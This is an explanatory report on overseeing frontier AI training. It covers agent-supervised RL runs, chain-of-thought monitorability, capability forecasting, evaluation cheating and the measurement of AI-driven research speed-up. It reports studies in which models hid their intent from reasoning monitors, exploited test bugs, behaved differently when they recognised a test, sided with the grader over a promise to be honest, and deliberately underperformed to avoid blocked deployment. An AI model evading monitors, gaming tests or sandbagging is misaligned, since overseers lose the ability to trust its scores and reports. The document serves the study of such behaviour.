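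When a Perceptor reports a problem, three agents called Proposers each write their own diagnosis. The Tuner looks for adjustments to the current settings, the Innovator looks for new methods, and the Reviewer looks for bugs. They criticise one another's proposals for up to five rounds and run tests that take little compute and need no training. Each Proposer then ranks the remaining proposals. With $m$ proposals, first place is worth $m$ points, second place $m-1$, and so on down to one. The two with the most points go to a final vote, but a failed check blocks a proposal however many votes it gets.

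The last agent, the Orchestrator, decides whether to apply the winner. It can leave the run alone, change a setting while the run continues, or stop the run, alter the code and resume from a checkpoint. After a change, it checks that the change took effect and compares the results with earlier ones. It can undo a change that made things worse.

AutoRL raised accuracy in the flawed mathematics run from 65.5% to 73.2%, while accuracy in the unsupervised copy fell to 56%. The supervising agents corrected the scoring program four times, mostly because it was misreading correct answers, and they added the missing penalty on drift and then strengthened it. In another experiment, a small model called Qwen3-4B had stopped improving at just under 30%. The agents fixed the scoring of multiple-choice answers, raised the entropy in stages and added a small penalty for repetitive wrong answers. The model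 reached 41.6%, compared with 31.3% for the best run with fixed settings.

The coding run lasted 14.7 days and failed 11 times. Seven of the failures involved invalid numbers, three came from machine or communication problems, and one came from a repair the agents had made. The agents undid the faulty part of the repair and kept the rest. The model's success rate rose from 52.3% to a peak of 65.1% and ended at 63.2%.

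These results are promising, but some are less certain than they look. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, AutoRL's version of Qwen3-4B scored 66.7% and the fixed-settings version 46.7%, a difference of only six problems out of 30. The agents also consulted test results while deciding what to change, which probably inflated the scores on those tests. The results also depend heavily on the supervising model. Qwen3-4B peaked at 41.6% with GPT-6.1 Sol but at 32.9% with GLM-5.2.

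The design of a system partly determines what work is left for people. In AutoRL, researchers set the objective, data, budget and tests, and the agents cannot change the tests. People also still have to supply the new ideas. In the Qwen3-4B run, the agents made 131 proposals, of which 110 concerned scoring or data. Only three would have changed the learning method, and the agents adopted none of them. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents can handle routine supervision while researchers work on bigger advances.

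The Perceptors watch for anything that might stop the model from improving, but their duties don't cover safety problems such as deception, unauthorised access or a dangerous new skill. A run that was steadily producing one of these could look healthy to them. AutoRL therefore replaces much of the on-call engineer's work and some of the work of catching reward hacking, but hardly any of what OpenAI's monitors do. A person would also want to read the agents' changes to the scoring program, which seems manageable for now because the agents adopted only 20 changes in the whole Qwen3-4B run.

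### Why written reasoning may reveal less

OpenAI's reviewers and investigators depend heavily on the chain of thought, and training can make it less informative. In reinforcement learning, the scoring program should score only the result of an attempt, not the reasoning. If it also scores the reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it matches what the model then does. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment that penalised models for "bad thoughts". Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models' reasoning no longer revealed the intent behind it.

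OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally scored chains of thought during some of its training. It built a system to detect this automatically, used it to search past runs, and concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had much effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence mostly convincing. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. That figure is one expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is useful because the expert works outside OpenAI.

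The same pressure arises in a subtler form, which is harder to remove, when engineers use a monitor's flags to decide whether to change a run. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour during a run, and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause it. If engineers keep modifying a run until the flags stop, the model may misbehave less or may only write less about its misbehaviour, and the drop in flags would not show which.

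This is why OpenAI tests monitorability directly. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed three kinds of test. An intervention test changes the task, for instance by adding a hint towards a wrong answer, and checks whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model. A process test asks the monitor how the model reached its answer. An outcome-property test asks about a feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task that has no honest solution. The score multiplies two rates:

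$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{true positive rate}\times\text{true negative rate}.$$

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The first monitor in the invented laboratory would score $0.90\times0.995\approx0.90$, even though it raises 55 false alarms for every real one. The score doesn't depend on how rare misbehaviour is, so a laboratory can't use it alone to decide how many people to hire.

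The tests can also mislead in the other direction. During one large reinforcement learning run, the score for sandbagging appeared to collapse, as if the model had learned to hide it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the drop to chance. For each problem they had sampled 30 answers with a hint towards a wrong answer and 30 without, and estimated the effect of the hint as

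$$\widehat{TE}=\hat p_1-\hat p_0,$$

where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the shares of answers showing the behaviour with and without the hint. They kept the problems where this came out positive. But when a hint has no effect at all, chance alone makes the estimate positive about half the time. Late in the run the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was failing to find something that wasn't there. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to choose which problems to keep and the rest to calculate the score. With this method, too few problems remain after about step 600 to report a score at all.

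The decline that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra is more worrying. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model's release, OpenAI wrote that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models on its standard tests. When Astra misbehaved, its chain of thought contained less incriminating information. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally easy to interpret and monitor.

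The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the system card quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He thinks OpenAI should expect this monitoring to have little value soon, if it has any now, in the cases where it matters. He may turn out to be right, but the results so far don't show that, because monitors that could see actions as well as reasoning still caught particular attempts at sabotage and escape.

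OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) offers a partial explanation. It measures how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture make models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write, which is another reason to record where training data came from. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

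Neither measurement caught a model in a deception. In separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at evading monitors, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the study. OpenAI's earlier work also suggests that laboratories can partly choose how easy their models are to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing to do the same job. A company answering millions of requests therefore has a reason to prefer the model that writes less.

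### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI also published a measurement that may give early warning of this problem. Perplexity measures how well a base model, one that has finished its initial training on text but not yet gone through reinforcement learning, predicts the next token. The published figures are its logarithm, which is the same quantity as the loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

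Here $p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A lower score is better. OpenAI uses a fixed collection of its own code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. If these scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

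These small differences seem to matter a lot, but nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he admitted OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. An overseer can therefore use perplexity to judge when a new model warrants a wider search for unexpected abilities, but not where to look.

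*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning, and argues that every leading laboratory should publish the two measurements together. A laboratory could then estimate, before reinforcement learning begins, how much the finished model might be able to do without writing down its reasoning.

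Perplexity would be difficult to compare across laboratories. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the score depends on the training data and on how each company divides text into tokens, and that OpenAI's own test contains rather little text. The larger limitation is that perplexity leaves out everything that happens after the initial training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, so anyone watching only perplexity would have missed most of the progress in the almost three years between them, when OpenAI's models learned to reason at length.

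## Telling a real jump in capability from a false one

When a checkpoint scores far higher on a test than anyone expected, either the model has gained an ability or something is wrong with the measurement. An overseer can call a score surprising only if someone forecast it before the test.

### Forecasting a run from smaller runs

Developers forecast the results of a planned large model by training a series of small models in the same way and measuring how their results change with the amount of computing. They fit a curve, called a scaling law, to these results and extend it to the large model. This works well for the loss, but an overseer cares more about which tasks the model can do, and that is harder to predict.

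Researchers disagree about how hard it is to predict a model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests). *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that scores on several popular benchmarks rise predictably with the computing used in a model's initial training. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that a simple scaling law fit closely only 39% of the time. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

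A forecast's reliability also depends on how far it extrapolates. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts for one family of models were useful only when they drew on models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve used for forecasting with a small neural network that learns from the histories of other models, which cut the average error across 66 tasks from 3.56% to 1.99%.

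The worst case is a task that every small model fails, because a row of zeros gives no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by giving the small models help, such as part of a worked solution. With enough help even a weak model solves some problems, and its accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers then fit one curve to computing and help together. In its simplest form it is

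$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(k_0+k_1C+k_2H)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of the amount of computing, $H$ is the amount of help, and the fit determines the constants $k_0$, $k_1$ and $k_2$. The formula adds the effects of help and computing, so one unit of help has the same effect as $k_2/k_1$ units of $C$. Setting $H=0$ gives the forecast for a large model working alone.

Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted a large model's score on school mathematics to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, using models with at most a thousandth of its computing. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, their method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. They chose cases in which some of the models scored zero, so 21 points is not typical of all forecasts. The method needs worked solutions or a stronger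 model to supply the hints, and a developer worried about an ability that no model has yet shown may have neither.

In reinforcement learning, the forecast can come from the early part of the same run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes testing the model every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitting an S-shaped curve to the pass rate. A simple curve of this kind is

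$$P(C)=\frac{A}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $C$ is now the computing itself, $A$ is the level at which the pass rate flattens out, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed to get halfway there, and $B$ sets how steep the climb is. The early part of a run may say little about $A$. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a curve that levels off and a curve that keeps rising both fitted the observed training well. Two forecasters could therefore agree about everything so far and disagree about next week, when one would see a jump and the other would see the trend continuing.

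### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some abilities may be hard to forecast because they really do appear suddenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that small models lack but that appear once models pass a certain size or amount of computing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks as examples.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that sudden jumps in capability might come from the scoring. For example, suppose a ten-token answer earns a mark only if every token is right. If the model's chance of getting each token right climbs from 60% to 80% to 95%, its chance of earning the mark climbs from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly on a graph of marks, even though the model's accuracy per token improved steadily.

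*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of this research, concludes that a careful choice of measure removes some of the irregularity but not all of it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that much of the rest is due to chance. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add longer numbers than it had practised on and a group that could not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. Researchers who train one model at each size, as most do, would probably see a jump.

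The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of error, so the scoring had not created them. The same thing happened with a language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers reset its last layer 80 times, each time retraining it on text that was 10% multiple-choice exam questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the others did at least as well as guessing.

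*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines single training runs, which is closer to an overseer's situation. The researchers used five model sizes with ten random seeds each. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, between one saved checkpoint and the next, and at a different point for each seed. Larger models tended to acquire it earlier. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens the model uses. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the ability too, so the jump was a real change in the model.

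So a forecast can be right on average and still be wrong for every run. If 60% of runs would end at 10% and the other 40% at 65%, the average is 32%, and no run lands within 20 points of it. However, these experiments tested narrow skills in models that are tiny by present standards. Scores on a broad test should rise more smoothly because they average many small jumps, so a sudden rise there needs more explanation than a sudden rise in one skill.

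### Checking the gap against chance

In this invented example, a laboratory forecasts that a checkpoint will solve 32% of a set of coding tasks, with a standard error of 3 points. (The standard error is the typical size of a chance error.) The checkpoint solves 94 of 200 tasks, or 47%. Those 200 tasks are only a sample of what the laboratory could have asked, so the score has a standard error too:

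$$\sqrt{\frac{0.47\times 0.53}{200}}\approx 3.5\text{ points},\qquad \sqrt{3^2+3.5^2}\approx 4.6\text{ points}.$$

The second figure combines the two errors, and the 15-point gap is about 3.2 times that figure. If the forecast was right, a gap this big in either direction would arise by chance about once in 1,000 comparisons. One such gap is not conclusive, because a laboratory that tests 50 abilities at each of 20 checkpoints makes 1,000 comparisons in a single run and should expect about one gap this big by chance.

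The overseer therefore repeats the test on new tasks before acting. Suppose the checkpoint solves 90 of 200, or 45%. The gap has shrunk to 2.8 standard errors, but it is stronger evidence than before because the overseer chose this comparison in advance instead of noticing it among 1,000 others. The gap is now unlikely to be the result of a lucky selection of tasks.

A bad forecast is still a likely explanation, since both comparisons used the same forecast of 32%. The standard error of 3 points also assumes that the laboratory extended the right kind of curve, and the errors that van Adrichem and colleagues measured show that such forecasts can be far off. The laboratory could test this by giving the previous checkpoint the same 200 new tasks. If that checkpoint solves 44% of them, the forecast was too low and there was no sudden jump. If it solves 31%, the ability appeared between the two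 checkpoints.

Outside evaluators usually can't see a laboratory's smaller runs, so they compare a new model with the trend of earlier ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it on trend. But the uncertainty range was 75 to 350 minutes, so even a horizon twice as long would have fallen within it.

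A longer series of results can show more reliably whether a jump is real. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR later concluded that progress at Anthropic really had sped up, with benchmark scores rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

### Cheating, scaffolds and bad test items

Even if chance can't explain a higher score, the model may not be more capable. It may have cheated. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

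| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Depending on how cheating is scored, the same attempts give an estimate of a day and a half of human work or nearly seven working weeks. Counting the attempts where the model cheated as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

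METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That conclusion is sensible but not fully independent, since OpenAI supplied the other scores and had the right to approve the post. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

Models cheat at such different rates that no single correction would work for all of them. In later tests by the startup Gray Swan, the rate of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The surest remedy is to repair the flaw the model exploited and rerun the task.

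The scaffold can change a score just as much without any cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. With a scaffold that also preserved its private reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, the same model scored 99.9%. The two runs used different settings for reasoning effort, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and with reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% with the second scaffold.

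Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this too. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) On the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large jump, but about 37 of the 92 points between the two reported scores came from changing the scaffold.

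When an agent can rewrite its own scaffold, its score may rise during a training run even though the new weights are no better than the old ones. The system as a whole has improved, and an overseer should want to know that, but inspecting the training data won't explain the improvement. Running the old checkpoint in the new scaffold would separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the weights.

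A model may also have seen the test items, or similar ones, during training. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes a possible case in which Claude Opus 5 scored about four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3 but was in a statistical tie with two rival models on held-out puzzles of the same type. In one game it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. This could result from leaked puzzles or from practice on similar games. Either way, the record overstated how well Opus 5 handled unfamiliar problems compared with its rivals.

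Faulty test items usually lower a score, so repairing them can produce a false jump. Suppose the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers to 30 of the 200 coding tasks, and the model already solves half of those 30. When an engineer fixes the program, the score rises by 7.5 percentage points. This could easily happen in a run like AutoRL's, where the supervising agents corrected the scoring program four times. The laboratory should rescore earlier checkpoints with the repaired program before comparing them with new ones.

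### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced how it grew in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, during reinforcement learning that aimed only at ability and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of attempts in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The run had included no training on tests like these.

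The share stayed at zero throughout on tests of ability. This only slightly reassures an overseer who is measuring ability, because a broader habit, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, grew on both kinds of test. Metagaming means reasoning about how somebody will score or monitor the attempt instead of about the task itself. It increased even where the model's reasoning got no longer, so longer reasoning does not explain it.

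Newer models show more evaluation awareness, at least by Anthropic's measure. Its investigators use tools that examine a model's internal activity, and they count the transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's system card, where the share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly says whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection, because nobody can correct the scores without that information.

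A model might cheat less on a test only because it recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. Although peralice calls the result very tentative, it is a reason to be careful with low cheating rates like the best of Gray Swan's.

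OpenAI found the opposite in November, when its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models had often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, but the result suggests that an overseer can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error depends on what the model thinks the test is measuring.

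Training against bad behaviour can make it harder to tell whether a model has really improved. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising that they were being tested.

### Models that favour the grader

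A model that reasons about its grader (the program or person scoring its work) may also start to put the grader's preferences first. An ordinary test can't reveal this, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In the Apollo and OpenAI paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of a checkpoint from o3's reinforcement learning, again without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between completing the task and keeping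 a promise they had made to a supervisor to be honest.

With an earlier checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 24% of the time. With a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The researchers also tested whether the later model was simply easier to influence with documents, using coding tasks and invented preferences about details such as quotation mark style. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader when the documents set the grader against users or developers, but its behaviour changed comparatively little when they set two other authorities against each other. The growing influence was therefore mostly specific to the grader, though its strength varied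 from test to test.

Reward hacking seems to make the tendency much stronger. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 86 points in an open model deliberately trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

Part of a rising score may come from the model getting better at predicting how its work will be graded. If the test uses the same sort of grader as the training, the score can go up while the work gets no better. A differently built grader, or people marking a sample by hand, would be a useful check. Højmark and colleagues' method is more direct, but it requires fine-tuning at least two copies of every checkpoint of interest. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work, but a capable model may treat that as a test and choose whatever it predicts the evaluator wants to see.

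### Abilities that a test misses

A test can also understate a model's capability. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record as the game went on, so the model had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

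Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can give. Besides improving the scaffold, testers can give the model tools or allow it more attempts. Anthropic says its evaluation team has built a system that connected Claude to new tools to draw out as much ability as possible in one field. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, which matters if someone misusing it would recognise a success.

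*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after the initial stage often draws out abilities a model already had, so models built with similar amounts of computing can perform very differently. A low score at an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Outside testers depend on the developer for much of this. For its evaluation of Sol, METR received a "railfree" version of the model, access to its raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

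A model that underperforms on purpose is a harder problem, because better tools don't remove its reason to underperform. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a test in which o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment. The released model deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of attempts, up from 1.7% at the end of the ability-focused training. They also ran a version where a low score would block deployment. Comparing a model's answers under the two conditions could reveal a hidden ability, as long as the model believes what it is told.

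Stronger elicitation complicates forecasting. If a laboratory tests its small models with a basic scaffold and its large one with its best scaffold, the difference will create a false jump in the scores. The laboratory needs one test that holds everything except the model fixed, to compare checkpoints, and another that uses the strongest elicitation it can manage, to find out how capable the model is. ARC Prize has settled on a similar approach and will report scores from both of its scaffolds, clearly labelled.

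When a model already solves every task in a test, it can improve without its score changing, and better elicitation won't reveal the gain. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new evaluations for AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, so people still have to write the harder tests.

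## Measuring how much AI speeds up its own development

A model can score well on tests of AI research without making a laboratory much faster. The laboratory's researchers may rarely use it, or something else may be slowing their work. Overseers also measure how much of the work AI does inside a company and whether the company's models are improving faster than before. Published estimates of the speed-up in 2026 ranged from 1.4 times to 12 times, mostly because they measured different things.

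### Counting the work that AI does

The simplest measure is the share of new code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share is easy to measure, but it leaves out the work of deciding what to build, and it counts useless code as much as useful code.

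The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. One reason is that engineers now take on jobs they would never have done by hand. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on the job, so the estimate overstates the time saved.

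OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The ratio is based on how long agents run, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem. It therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had in effect quadrupled its research staff. Use also varied widely among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

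The length of the tasks a model can complete is closer to a measure of its ability. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later it could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. These figures are time horizons of the kind METR estimates, so they can change severalfold depending on how METR counts cheating by the model.

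OpenAI has instead studied real work, using an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed some of the most exploratory research.

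In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition and still need a person to correct it every few hours.

### Anthropic's index and the Epoch AI scale

Anthropic's index is meant to measure whether people or AI are in charge of the work. It uses an automation scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The scale grades each piece of work by how people and AI divide it. AI "collaborates" at one grade and "leads" at a higher one. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), AI leads when it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects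 its course and approves the result.

Suppose an engineer wants to know why a model has become slow on long documents. If she works through the code with Claude and they write the fix together, Claude has presumably collaborated. If she types a one-sentence request, Claude finds the cause and tests a fix, and she corrects it once before approving it, Claude has led the work. Under full automation, the problem would be found and fixed without anyone having to ask.

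Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at the collaborating grade or higher. The share Claude led could have risen this much without a proportional increase in its usefulness. If a lot of work in February fell just short of the leading grade, a modest improvement in the model would have moved much of it into that grade.

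Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. A model that overrates Claude's contribution would inflate the index, and switching to a new version of the model could change the index even if the work stayed the same. People could check for the first problem by rating a random sample themselves, and for the second by having the same version rate the work from both February and August.

Bodkin and colleagues have a more serious concern about using the index to measure oversight. The definition requires a person to approve the work but not to understand it, so a team that approves every change unread could get the same score as a team that reads them all.

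A separate Epoch AI scheme divides AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI used this scheme to sort the text its agents produced. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the text.

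That small fraction is only mildly reassuring. An agent may write 100,000 words of code to build an experiment and 50 words recommending that the laboratory drop it, and the 50 words may matter more. An overseer can better measure agents' influence over decisions by counting how often people follow their recommendations.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement in research. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked different models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers. It rated the answer from the best model in November 2025 better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the answer from the best model in April 2026 better 64% of the time. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement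 than the researchers, because, as Anthropic points out, it chose only moments when they had done badly.

### Why tenfold gains shrink

A laboratory doesn't become ten times faster when one of its tasks does. If a share $a$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the total speed-up is

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}.$$

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster part will speed up a whole machine. With $s=10$, a share of 0.5 gives a total speed-up of 1.8, and a share of 0.8 gives 3.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, the total speed-up could not exceed $1/(1-a)$, which is 2 for the first share and 5 for the second.

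The share $a$ has to be a share of the time the work took before AI sped it up, so Anthropic's 80% of merged code can't be put into the formula to get a speed-up of 3.6. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, with 40 days of writing code, 20 days of planning and analysis, and 40 days of waiting for experiments to finish. If agents write all the code ten times faster, the project takes 64 days, a speed-up of 1.6. If they also do the planning and analysis ten times faster, it takes 46 days, a speed-up of 2.2. Waiting now takes up 40 of the 46 days, so even faster coding, planning and analysis can't raise the speed-up above 2.5.

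Anthropic has already encountered this effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes. This may remove the delay, but it also removes one of the points at which a person used to check the code.

AI can speed up a single task far more than the project it belongs to. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But if that kind of work took up a fifth of a project, doing it 52 times faster would shorten the project by only about 20%.

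The supply of computing also limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week. If its agents propose 500, it still runs 100. It may choose better experiments or make each one smaller, but it won't learn five times as much. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but notes that its supply of computing had also grown a great deal, so agents don't account for all of the increase. It expects computing to matter more as other delays disappear.

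The formula can underestimate the speedup because it assumes that people do the same work in the same order, whereas a researcher with four agents can try four approaches at once. It can also overestimate the speedup because it leaves out work that AI creates, such as checking a plausible result that turns out to be false. It is still a good first check on a dramatic claim.
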